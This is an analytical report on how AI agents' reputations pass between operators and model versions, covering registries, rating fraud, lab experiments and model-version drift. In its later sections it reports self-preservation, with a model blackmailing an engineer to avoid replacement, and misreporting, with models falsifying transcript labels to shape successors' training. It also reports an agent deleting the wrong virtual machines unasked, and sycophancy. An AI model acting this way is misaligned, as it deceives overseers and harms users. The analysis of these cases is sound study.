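The Agent Name Service, a directory proposed in 2025, puts the version in the agent's name, so shops would notice when ParcelDesk moved from version 1 to version 2. Somebody would then have to decide what happens to the ratings. If they belonged to the full name, every routine update would start with a blank record, and an operator could escape a bad record by raising the version number. If they belonged only to the part that stays the same, a new model would inherit everything, as in ERC-8004. A registry could avoid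 both problems by storing ratings for each version and showing the ratings for all versions together.

Blockchain registry developers have so far shown little interest in tracking agent versions. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *Minimal Agent Registry*, a rival to ERC-8004 that lets anyone set up a registry, recommends fields for an agent's name, description and service address, but not for its version.

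### Tokens that nobody can transfer

ERC-8004 keeps a separate record on each blockchain. An operator with bad ratings on Base can register again on Ethereum and show customers only the new record. The operator can list its other registrations in the description file, but nothing checks the list.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, adds a single identity that links an agent's registrations on different blockchains and combines their ratings into one score out of 10,000. The proposal makes the identity's token non-transferable so that a buyer can't inherit trust it did not earn. Penalties stay with the identity even if the operator unlinks the registration where the misconduct happened, but good ratings count only while the registration is linked. RNWY, a company that registers agents, also adds a non-transferable token alongside ERC-8004, so a new operator's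 agent has to start from zero.

These tokens can't be transferred on the blockchain, but the identity can still be sold. A TAP identity belongs to an account, and whoever has the account's private key controls the identity. ParcelDesk's operator could sell that key, or the company that holds it, without moving the token.

A ban on transfers may even favour dishonest buyers. Someone who buys the private key instead can never be sure that the seller has not kept a copy. Suppose that in each period after the first there is a 10 per cent chance that the seller takes ParcelDesk back. An honest buyer who earns 10 per period would then value the name at no more than 52.6, instead of 100. A thief who plans to steal 60 in the first period doesn't care about later periods and can now outbid the honest buyer.

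A shared wallet, which needs signatures from several people, makes a sale safer because the seller can replace all the signers with the buyer's people without changing the wallet's address. TAP accepts shared wallets. Honest operators need them too, because an identity is permanently linked to its account, so an operator whose only key was stolen could not move its record to a safe account.

The per-chain tokens remain transferable, which seems to leave a way around the penalties. An operator could unlink its ERC-8004 agent, transfer that token to a second wallet it controls, and link it to a new TAP identity. The agent would keep its good ratings, while the penalty would stay with the abandoned identity.

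If TAP did prevent every sale, it would bring back the last-period problem for retiring operators, because they would have no name to sell. According to the proposal, TAP gives up the market for agents, but operators can name delegates in the agent's description instead.

### What the blockchains show

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every event in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They also downloaded the description files that the agents linked to, and examined payments and transaction costs. The data cover 173,473 registered agents.

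| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
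| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are therefore placeholders. The paper's abstract describes the 3, 4 and 15 per cent as agents with a live service, but the detailed analysis counts services listed in the files, so the share that works may be lower. More than half of the agents on Ethereum have no description file. Nearly half of the agents there came from 446 transactions, each of which registered several agents.

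OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* followed Ethereum for another four weeks, until 9 June. About 95 per cent of agents had no recorded clients, and only 35 agents had more than four. Agents rarely rated each other. OB-David cautions that these figures probably understate real use, because Ethereum's fees are high and much of what agents do never reaches a blockchain. Even so, very few agents on Ethereum have a record worth carrying over to a successor.

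Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by flagging those whose accounts first received money from the same source. This method could also flag unrelated people whose accounts were first funded by the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags, which points to automation. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

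The registry sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, because the same field can hold a score, a delay in milliseconds or an amount of revenue. One extreme value can therefore move an average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating moves the average to a target τ if its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm.

After its sale, ParcelDesk has 5,500 ratings averaging 90. A single new rating of 27,595 would bring the average back to 95 and cost about a quarter of a cent on Base. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the new owner would need 5,500 top ratings to do the same, costing about $15. The owner cannot rate the agent from the account that owns it, but can do so from a new account.

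The standard was not designed for customers to rely on this average. Its summary function requires a list of which reviewers to include, and its documentation warns against unfiltered scores. However, Xiong and colleagues point out that the services meant to judge the reviewers do not exist yet.

If customers trusted raw scores, the prospect of a sale could not keep a retiring operator honest, because a newcomer could fake a good record in an afternoon for a few dollars and would have no reason to buy ParcelDesk's.

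The sums at risk have been small so far. Among the agents on Base whose payments could be attributed, the median amount received was $0.70 and the average was $16.74. These data cannot show how operators would behave if they could steal more.

The usage data also provide little evidence about how agents inherit reputation. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Another platform, Execution Market, transferred 125 of 194. These transfers delivered new identities to the platforms' users, so the counts do not show how often established agents change hands. A shop that treated every transfer as a sale would suspect thousands of agents that had never had another operator. It is also not possible to reliably separate an agent's ratings by model version. Reviewers could add a version as a tag, but the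 paper's example tags are labels such as "reachable", "personality" and "revenues".

### What registry operators can do

A registry's operator can also change who benefits from a record, and a registry with low fees may profit from doing so. The registries' own documents describe the powers below.

| Registry | What the people in charge can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 reference contracts | Replace the registry's code, including its rules on ownership and ratings | Past events stay in the blockchain's public log |
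| TAP | Deduct up to the whole score in one penalty, and submit the ratings that make up the score | They can submit ratings only for registrations that the agent has linked |
| MCP registry | Edit an entry, mark it as deleted or erase its contents | They cannot change a server's name. A published policy restricts removals, and publishers can appeal |
| Microsoft 365 | Give an agent to a new owner and end the old owner's access | The power covers only agents made within the administrator's organisation |

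*ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation* explains that the owner of the contracts, the programs that run the registries, can replace their code without changing their addresses or stored data. New code could in principle reassign token 812 or ignore some of its ratings, even though the ERC-8004 drafts describe an agent's identifier as "censorship-resistant". Anyone could still reconstruct the original history from the public log, but a shop whose software only checks the registry for ParcelDesk's owner would see the new one.

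Administrators of the MCP registry can edit a published version of a server's entry, which its publisher cannot do. Under Model Context Protocol's *Admin Operations*, they can change everything in the entry except the server's name, apparently including the web address the name leads to. The steps in the guide require only one administrator's account.

Administrators seem more likely to moderate too little than too much. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* from Model Context Protocol limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and broken servers, and tells users to expect little or no moderation. A deleted server's description normally stays available, which preserves its history. However, the registry is still in preview, and its maintainers warn that they may reset its data.

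*ERC-8004 in production*, a post on an Ethereum forum, criticises using one registry for a whole blockchain, because a single stolen administrator key would affect every agent on it. Its author runs an alternative in which each token collection has its own registry, and no one can change which collection a registry serves. A rogue administrator would then threaten only one collection, but customers would have to find the right registry first.

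The Ethereum Name Service provides readable names for blockchain accounts, and its token holders govern it by vote. They could once upgrade the contract that holds some of the names. nick.eth warned that malicious voters could use an upgrade to seize names without their owners' consent, and proposed removing this power. The proposal passed, and the power was removed.

ERC-8004 would lose more by taking the same step, because upgrades may be the easiest way to fix it. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting each reviewer's influence and tying ratings to real payments or tasks. Some of these changes would need new code. The implementation guide suggests that the contracts' owner require several signatures for an upgrade or delay it after announcing it. A delay would give agents and customers time to object, or to copy the records elsewhere, before new rules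 took effect.

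## Laboratory experiments with people who can sell or repair a reputation

The sums on public agent registries are still too small to show whether a retiring operator would behave better if it could sell its name, or worse if customers would forgive it. Economists can create both situations in a laboratory. They teach volunteers, usually students, the rules of a game and pay them cash according to how they play.

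### Rewarding the player before you

The theories of Kreps and Crémer need each generation to reward the one before it for behaving well. *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* tested this with 77 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The researchers put them in lines, and each player made at most one choice, A or B. A player's earnings depended on that choice and on the next player's. In Dutch guilders, they were:

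| Your choice | Next player chooses A | Next player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 |
| B | 70 | 30 |

Choosing A cost a player 15 or 20 guilders and gave the previous player 35 or 40 more. Everyone earned 50 if all players chose A, and 30 if all chose B. After each choice there was a 10 per cent chance that the line ended, so nobody knew which period was the last. Players could see every earlier choice. A player who believes that the next player will answer A with A and B with B should choose A. If the next player might instead choose B regardless, A is still the better choice as long as the chance of a reward is at least 43 per cent.

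Only 5 of the 31 choices were A. In a second group, the instructions included advice, based on an earlier participant's suggestion, to choose A if everyone before you has chosen A, and otherwise B. In this group, 11 of the 30 choices were A, but the difference is only marginally significant with so few lines.

The students also wrote down a complete rule for playing the game. Without the advice, 28 of 39 wrote that they would always choose B, and only two wrote a rule that rewarded good conduct. With the advice, 20 of 38 wrote a rule that rewarded good conduct, but 16 would still always choose B. The researchers then drew the written rules at random to form a million simulated lines. Cooperation fell from 37 per cent to 7 per cent with the advice and held steady at 18 per cent without it. One early B made everyone who followed the advice choose B from then on.

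A more selective rule, which doesn't punish players who chose B only to punish someone else, raised cooperation in the simulations to 23 per cent. But always choosing B earned slightly more, with less risk.

For a name like ParcelDesk, choosing A would mean paying for a clean record and refusing a spoiled one. Most of these students did not discover such a rule on their own, and many ignored it when somebody explained it. Software could apply it more consistently. For example, a registry could refuse to pass on any record with a proven theft. It would still need to distinguish thieves from agents that had only refused to deal with a thief.

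A gradual handover doesn't seem to help much either. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-person organisations that replaced one member at a time with others that replaced both at once. When only one member was replaced, newcomers did respond to the organisation's history, as Crémer's theory requires, but there was at best weak evidence of more cooperation. An operator that replaces its staff one by one can't assume that the newcomers will give the existing staff a reason to stay honest.

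### Buying, inheriting and faking a reputation

In *The Value of Reputation*, Pfeiffer, Tran, Krumme and Rand (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The players could also buy and sell reputations. Trade increased cooperation in some versions of the game and reduced it in others. Prices were higher when a good reputation was worth more in the game. These results fit theories in which being able to sell a name gives its owner a reason to protect it, but also makes the name a poorer guide to its current owner.

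A successor can also inherit a business through work. In the experiment in *Recursive contracts, firm longevity, and rat races* (Bardsley, Erkal and colleagues, 2013), the old owners of firms offered contracts to young workers. Those who were hired became owners when they were old if the firm was still operating, and could then offer contracts to the next generation. The longer firms tended to last, the lower the wages were and the harder people worked. The effort people put into becoming owners used up much of the benefit of owning a firm.

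Suppose that owning ParcelDesk next period would be worth 100 to a junior, who discounts next period's value by 10 per cent. The promise of ownership is worth 45 today if ParcelDesk has a 50 per cent chance of surviving until then, and 81 if the chance is 90 per cent. As the chance of survival rises, the owner can offer a lower wage or demand more work, and juniors who compete for the job will accept, in effect paying for the name in advance.

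This result concerns effort, not honesty. If the owner rewards juniors for cheating shops, the promise of inheriting the firm encourages them to cheat. The retiring owner also gives the firm away, so the owner has no sale price to lose by cheating in the last period. Inheritance therefore gives the owner power over the juniors without restraining the owner.

In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), players of a prisoner's dilemma could pay to appear more cooperative than they were. Overall cooperation hardly changed, but faking was profitable. A registry's overall level of good conduct can therefore look healthy while dishonest participants profit at the expense of the rest.

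### When a damaged firm can reform

In *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery*, Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2026) studied whether the chance to repair a reputation makes people more willing to damage it. They ran 12 sessions, each with 18 to 24 business students from the University of Iowa. Each session had 24 rounds and lasted up to two hours. In each round, the researchers randomly paired every seller with a customer for two periods. Subjects earned $21.45 on average, including $5 for turning up.

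In period 1, a seller could use a safe method, which always produced an item worth 1,000 "francs" (the game's currency) to the customer, or a cheap method, which saved the seller 60 francs but produced a worthless item 95 per cent of the time. Some sellers could use only the safe method. They made up a quarter of sellers in the high-trust version and an eighth in the low-trust version. Customers knew these shares but not which kind of seller they faced, and stated the most they would pay. A worthless item amounted to a scandal, because it proved that the seller had chosen the cheap method. In period 2, sellers who had a choice in period 1 had to use the cheap method, because theory predicts that they would choose it in the last period anyway.

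The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **No reform:** The owner runs the firm, which closes after a scandal.
- **Reform under the same owner:** After a scandal, the firm pays 10 francs to reform. The reform has a 10 per cent chance of forcing the firm to use the safe method. Customers see that the firm has reformed but not whether the reform worked.
- **Reform with a new manager:** A hired manager runs the firm and loses the job after a scandal. A manager who avoids a scandal gets a bonus of 30 francs.

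In the low-trust version, an owner who is honest in period 1 earns 118 francs in period 2. Without reform, an owner who cheats saves 60 francs and has a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice and earning the 118 as well, for an average of 66. With reform, a cheating owner can expect about 140 francs, because a reformed firm still makes money, so cheating becomes the better choice. A hired manager can expect 90 francs from honesty and only 64.5 from cheating, because somebody else benefits from the reform.

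The results below come from the second half of each session, when the students knew the game better. The percentages show how often sellers who had a choice were honest in period 1.

| | No reform | Reform, same owner | Reform, new manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest choices, low trust | 75% | 49% | 71% |
| Honest choices, high trust | 68% | 58% | 66% |
| Average period 1 price, low trust | 717 | 555 | 666 |

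In the low-trust version, being able to reform cut honesty by 27 percentage points when the owner stayed, but hardly at all when the manager lost the job after a scandal. Customers seem to have anticipated this, since they offered much less to firms whose owners could reform and stay. In the high-trust version, the differences in honesty were small enough to be due to chance. The theory predicts this because a seller whom customers trust loses more in a scandal. In that version, honesty was worth 237 francs to an owner who could reform, and cheating about 146.

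Customers also put too much trust in reform, which usually failed. An item was worth 145 francs on average if it came from a reformed firm and 50 if it came from an unreformed one. After a scandal in the low-trust version, customers offered about 270 francs to reformed firms and 98 to the others.

However, the researchers fixed the sellers' period 2 earnings at the levels theory predicted, so those earnings did not depend on what the customers in the room offered. The customers paid firms without a scandal much more than predicted, an average of 525 francs in the low-trust version with reform and the same owner. If the owners' earnings had followed the real prices, honesty would have been worth about 474 francs and cheating about 275. Reform would still have roughly halved the cost of cheating, from 390 francs to 199, but honesty would have been more profitable. The experiment is good evidence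 that people respond to a smaller penalty, but weaker evidence that real customers would make the penalty too small to deter cheating.

### Releasing a "fixed" version

An operator whose agent has misbehaved can attempt a very similar reform. If shops discover that ParcelDesk has been stealing, its operator can change the model and the prompt and announce a fixed version under the same name. Shops can see the announcement but cannot tell whether the fix works. As with any record that partly survives misconduct, the theft is profitable if more than 44 per cent of the old business returns, so an operator that expects this from the start has a reason to steal. The operator can also announce a new fix after every scandal, whereas the firms in the experiment could reform only once.

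The arrangement with a new manager suggests a remedy, but whether it works depends on who is replaced. If the operator told ParcelDesk to steal, replacing the model would not help, because the operator would keep the money and the returning customers. The equivalent of dismissing the manager would be to transfer the record to a different operator and pay the old one nothing.

If the model stole against the operator's wishes, replacing it is a sensible repair. But an operator that expects shops to forgive the theft has less reason to test the next model carefully. Shops could instead let the new model earn back their business gradually, so that the operator still loses more than it saved by skipping the tests.

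An owner must also be willing to pay a manager a bonus for behaving well. In Noe and colleagues' theory, the owner gains less from paying this bonus when customers already trust the firm. A company that owns an agent with a long, clean record might therefore neglect the pay and supervision of the engineers who run it. The experiment didn't test whether owners would do this, because the researchers set the bonus themselves.

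### From students to operators

These experiments are more informative about operators than about AI models, because the players were people deciding whether to give up money now for money later. The results suggest that the ParcelDesk calculations are right about which way people respond but too exact about how much. In the Iowa experiment, between 25 and 42 per cent of choices were dishonest even where honesty paid better. A deposit or sale price that only just makes honesty profitable would therefore leave many operators cheating, so a safe level would have to be well above that minimum.

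Using students as subjects may be less of a problem than it seems, because Noe and colleagues cite surveys of experiments that generally found little difference between students and business professionals. The small stakes are a bigger concern. A student who cheats for a few dollars risks almost nothing, while an operator might be able to take a year's income in an afternoon and disappear. Larger sums could make people more careful or more tempted, and we can't tell which from games worth about $20.

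The researchers also told the subjects how many sellers were reliable, how often the cheap method failed and how likely a reform was to work. A shop looking at a fixed version of ParcelDesk has to guess all of this, often from the operator's own announcement.

The biggest difference is that AI agents can be copied. Each student had one place in the game and could not return under a new name, run a hundred sellers at once or hand over a firm while keeping a duplicate. In the Tilburg experiment, every player except the last had exactly one successor, so everyone knew whose choice would reward or punish them. ParcelDesk's operator could sell the name to a buyer and keep running a copy under a different name. Shops that wanted to reward or punish the operator would then have to work out which of the two it still controlled.

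## Comparisons of model versions: does an old record predict new behaviour?

A shop that knows exactly who runs ParcelDesk still has to guess how ParcelDesk's next model will behave. Ratings in public registries help little because they rarely show which model did which job. The best evidence comes from researchers and developers running the same tests on successive versions.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

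Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4 was right 84 per cent of the time in March and 51 per cent, roughly chance, in June. GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

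Some of any measured difference between versions is noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that in the 2023 study the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. A fall of two or three percentage points might therefore be noise, but a fall of 33 is far too large.

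A well-known failure of this kind came in April 2025. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update of 24 and 25 April made the model flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

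The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released it. OpenAI suspects that one cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. An agent's record often consists of similar ratings. If ParcelDesk's new model always agreed that the cheapest courier would do, its ratings might rise while its advice got worse.

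OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, and its *Deployment safety* page lists two for GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. Outsiders still find large changes in models whose names stay the same. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Better at some things, worse at others

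Developers now often publish comparisons with their earlier models. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new family, write a new final reply to each. It also had GPT-5.5 write new final replies, so that both sets were produced the same way, and then used software to label them. The first three rows below come from these replays, and the others from separate tests.

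| What OpenAI measured | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with disallowed sexual content | 0.05% (GPT-5.5) | 0.07% |
| Disallowed replies about mental health | 0.03% (GPT-5.5) | 0.02% |
| Misreporting whether work was complete | GPT-5.5 | About 30% less often |
| Score on tasks for health professionals, adjusted for length | 51.8 (GPT-5.5) | 60.5 |
| Score for resisting instructions planted in search results and tool output, out of 1 | 0.70 (GPT-5.4) | 0.91 |
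| Severe overreach in coding work | GPT-5.5 | More often |

The better resistance to planted instructions would help ParcelDesk, which reads couriers' web pages, but the overreach would be a problem. OpenAI counts an action as severe if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it chose three others without asking and shut down programs running on them. OpenAI says such behaviour remains rare, but users relying on GPT-5.5's cleaner record would have had too little warning of it.

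Small changes in these figures should be treated with caution. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's replayed replies with its original ones, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Comparing two replays should cancel some of this error, but a change of 30 or 40 per cent is still not much larger than the typical error.

Anthropic's newer models are not always better behaved either. In June 2026, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind the older Mythos Preview. Opus 5 then achieved Anthropic's best results, but the next model tested, Mythos 5.1, was slightly worse. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe people who claim, without proof, to have permission, but less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or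 falsely claim to have finished a task. A thief posing as a shop's owner might therefore be more likely to fool ParcelDesk after an upgrade from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1, even if its other work improved.

Mythos 5 responded worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its Claude app. An operator using the same model with its own instructions would not automatically get that fix, so the developer's record does not fully apply to the operator's agent.

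A single overall score can hide changes like these. Kaplan retrained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, but an average over all the tests would have missed this. One of the models could reason before answering. Its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and the change appeared only at 90 per cent.

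An operator that tested ParcelDesk with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money could therefore get behaviour it had never tested. Kaplan caused the change deliberately and used small models, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates cause one.

### The same identity on three models

An operator might hope that ParcelDesk's files, which set out its purpose and rules, will keep its behaviour steady when the model changes. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) built a benchmark to test how well agents keep to such files. They wrote 16 fictional identities, each with a name, a predecessor, a mission, values in order of priority and rules about who may change them. They installed each identity on GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, making 48 agents, and gave each agent 32 tests in separate conversations.

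In some tests, the agent must state facts about itself. In others, it must choose between lawful actions according to its values, reject a false predecessor, or accept an authorised change and refuse an unauthorised one. Another AI model grades the answers.

The benchmark compares agents that Zhao and Zhao set up separately on each model. It does not follow one agent through a change of model, which they name as a next step, but it can show how much the model matters when the identity file stays the same. The scores below are percentages, averaged over eight identities in each group.

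| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the identity, first group | 75.9 | 71.4 | 77.7 |
| Acting on its values, first group | 56.2 | 56.8 | 79.7 |
| Remembering the identity, second group | 79.9 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| Acting on its values, second group | 65.6 | 55.7 | 83.3 |

The three models remembered their identities about equally well but differed by more than 20 points in acting on them. A new model could therefore recite ParcelDesk's rules as accurately as the old one but follow them less reliably. Kang and colleagues also found that models differ in behaviour despite professing the same commitments.

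The exact scores are uncertain. Zhao and Zhao collected only one answer per test from each agent, and all three models came from OpenAI. When a Claude model regraded the first group's answers, the average score was 12.5 points lower, and the new grade matched the original less than half the time.

Names in the answers can be counted without a grader. All 48 agents named their predecessor when asked directly, but only one did when asked to describe in four sentences who it was, where it came from, what it was there to do and how it addressed its collaborator. In a follow-up with eight agents, seven gave their name, predecessor and form of address when the prompt explicitly asked for them, and none gave all three in response to the vaguer prompt. A shop that wants to know about ParcelDesk's predecessor should therefore ask explicitly for the predecessor's name and check the answer against the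 signed key chain.

### How much of the old record to count

If behaviour can change this much, shops may want to count the old record for less. Suppose ParcelDesk completed 1,000 jobs with its old model and failed on 10. Its new model has now done n jobs and failed on f of them. If each old job counts for a share w of a new one, the estimated failure rate is

(10w + f) / (1,000w + n).

The new version's own conduct carries the most weight once n exceeds 1,000w. Suppose the new model is worse and fails on 5 per cent of jobs.

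| Weight of each old job | What the old record counts as | New jobs needed to outweigh it | Estimate after 100 new jobs, 5 failures | Estimate after 1,000 new jobs, 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 1,000 jobs, 10 failures | 1,001 | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| One tenth | 100 jobs, 1 failure | 101 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Not at all | Nothing | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Counting the old jobs in full hides the problem for a long time. Ignoring them also has a drawback, because a few new jobs are weak evidence. A new model that is exactly as good as the old one, with a 1 per cent failure rate, has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first 20 jobs. With one failure in those 20 jobs, its failure rate would appear to be 5 per cent, while the one-tenth rule would give 1.7 per cent. A model that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 jobs without a failure.

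The best weight depends on how much versions usually differ. Let p be the old failure rate, N the number of old jobs and σ the typical difference (the standard deviation) between one version's failure rate and the next. The old record is then worth roughly

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)/N + σ²)

new jobs. With p at 1 per cent, N at 1,000 and σ at one percentage point, this comes to about 90 jobs, so counting each old job as a tenth is about right. If versions typically differed by only 0.1 points, the old record would be worth about 908 jobs, and if they differed by 3 points, about 11.

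A longer record hardly helps. If σ is one point, 5,000 old jobs are worth about 97 new ones, because extra jobs make the estimate for the old model more precise but give no information about how the new one differs. The developers' reports suggest that σ also varies with the type of conduct, so shops should probably weight punctual delivery and respect for spending limits separately. An operator could justify giving the old record more weight by replaying old bookings with the new model, as OpenAI does with conversations, although shops would need some way to check the results.

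Discounting an old version's record can also give an operator an incentive to change models after a poor run. Suppose ParcelDesk had failed on 300 of its 1,000 jobs. If shops ignored the old version's record, its operator could erase those failures by changing the model. If they counted each old job as one tenth of a new one, 100 clean jobs after the change would lower the estimated failure rate from 30 to 15 per cent. If they counted old jobs in full, the rate would fall only to 27 per cent.

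Discounting a good record when the model changes can also tempt an honest operator to steal. If ParcelDesk were going to lose more than 44 per cent of its future business because of the change anyway, its operator would be better off stealing just before the switch.

A better rule would discount only the parts of the old record that depend on the model. A theft the operator ordered should still count in full after the switch, but late bookings and misread addresses can count for less because they are more likely to depend on the model. This requires a record of which version did each job and some way to tell the operator's misconduct from the model's mistakes.

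### A European rule for inherited evidence

The case for inheriting a record is strongest when two models are nearly the same. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misbehaviour and expected similar results for Fable 5, because both use the same underlying model.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a formal rule for such cases. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter covers large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control, not the reliability of an agent like ParcelDesk.

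The rule lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
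- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- After looking for risks afresh, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
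- The developer knows of no difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison to the AI Office. It then doesn't have to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk, or give them free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip updating its safety report every six months. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the report for a model that qualifies.

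The developer can also lose these exemptions if the reference model stops counting as safe. It then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. A serious incident involving either model can also require an updated report on the other if the incident seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable.

This rule is stricter than ERC-8004, under which a new model keeps the old ratings without any test. But the developer chooses the reference model and could pick a flattering one, and models released before the chapter can serve as references without having passed the full assessment. The rule also depends on quick benchmarks and on differences the developer knows about, so it could miss a change like the one in GPT-4o, which OpenAI's tests didn't detect and only a few testers sensed.

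## Does a model have reason to protect its successor's record?

A retiring shopkeeper who plans to sell the shop's name has reason to protect it, even without caring what happens to the shop afterwards, because a good name raises the price. Nobody pays ParcelDesk's outgoing model for its record, so the fact that its successor will inherit that record can affect how it handles its last few jobs only if it cares about something that happens after it has gone.

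A model might care about its successor's record because the successor will serve the same goals, or because it regards newer models in its family as itself. Even if the successor doesn't inherit its reputation, training can make a model behave well however long it has left, and someone can reward or penalise it before it retires. None of this requires the model to be conscious, only that its behaviour changes with what it expects to happen.

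### Goals that the successor will also serve

Suppose the operator has told the model to earn as much as possible for the business, and the model would steal to do it. Stealing in its last period would bring in an extra 50 but destroy future business worth 90. If the model's goal includes what the business earns after the model retires, it will not steal.

The model also has to believe that its successor will inherit the record and pursue the same goal. If it gives each a 70 per cent chance, independently, the expected loss falls to 44 and stealing is the better choice. At 80 per cent each, the expected loss is about 58, which is enough to deter stealing.

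An operator can easily break this link by accident. If the operator tells the model to maximise this quarter's income and retires it at the end of the quarter, the 90 counts for nothing. If the operator plans to give the successor a different goal, a clean record does little for the present model's goal. The model usually can't learn what will happen to ParcelDesk's record unless the operator puts it in the prompt.

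There is some evidence that a model resists replacement less when its successor shares its values. In a test from May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In the passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so more often when the emails implied that the replacement did not share its values, but it still did so in 84 per cent of runs when they said that the replacement shared them. The test did not involve a record, and the line about long-term goals probably encouraged the blackmail.

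Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested a case closer to inheritance. They asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". They told the models in the prompt that the developer would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

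Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 attempts. The rate fell to 27.8 per cent without the warning, and to 16.7 per cent when the researchers reversed it, telling the model that the developer would discourage the behaviour in transcripts labelled "compliant" instead. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4 per cent with the original warning to 3.3 per cent with the reversed one. In one reasoning transcript, Opus 4.8 described a truthful label as "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did". Models from other companies gave the wrong label in 1 to 14 per cent of attempts, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend.

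Stricter instructions cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 per cent, mostly because it stopped giving usable labels. Some Claude models gave wrong labels even when they had an explicit option to decline.

These models falsified a record to influence their successors. A model that wants ParcelDesk's successor to start with a good record could behave well, but it could also hide what it did. If it can delete complaints, it can take the 60 and still pass on business worth 90. Letting the successor inherit the record would then give the model a reason to cover up a theft, so the model must not be able to edit the record.

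### What counts as the same AI

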